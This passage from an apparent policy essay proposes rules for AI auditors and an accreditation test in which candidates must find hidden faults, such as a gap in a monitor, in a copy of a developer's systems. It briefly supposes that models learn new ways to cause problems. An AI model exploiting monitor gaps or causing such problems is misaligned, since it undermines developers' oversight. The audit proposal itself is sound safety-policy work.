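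On balance, it makes sense to set rules for auditors' conduct now and leave their methods open. The six companies could begin by disclosing each auditor's scope, fees, commercial ties and right to publish, which requires no new institution. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, considers expertise and repeatable tests important, as well as access. An accreditation body could eventually test auditors' expertise directly.

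For example, the accrediting body could hide ten faults in a realistic copy of a developer's systems, such as a forgotten account or a gap in a monitor, and require candidates to find at least eight. A candidate with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 50% chance about 5% of the time. Candidates could use any methods. The body would need new faults every year, because details of the old ones would spread and because models would have learned new ways to cause problems.
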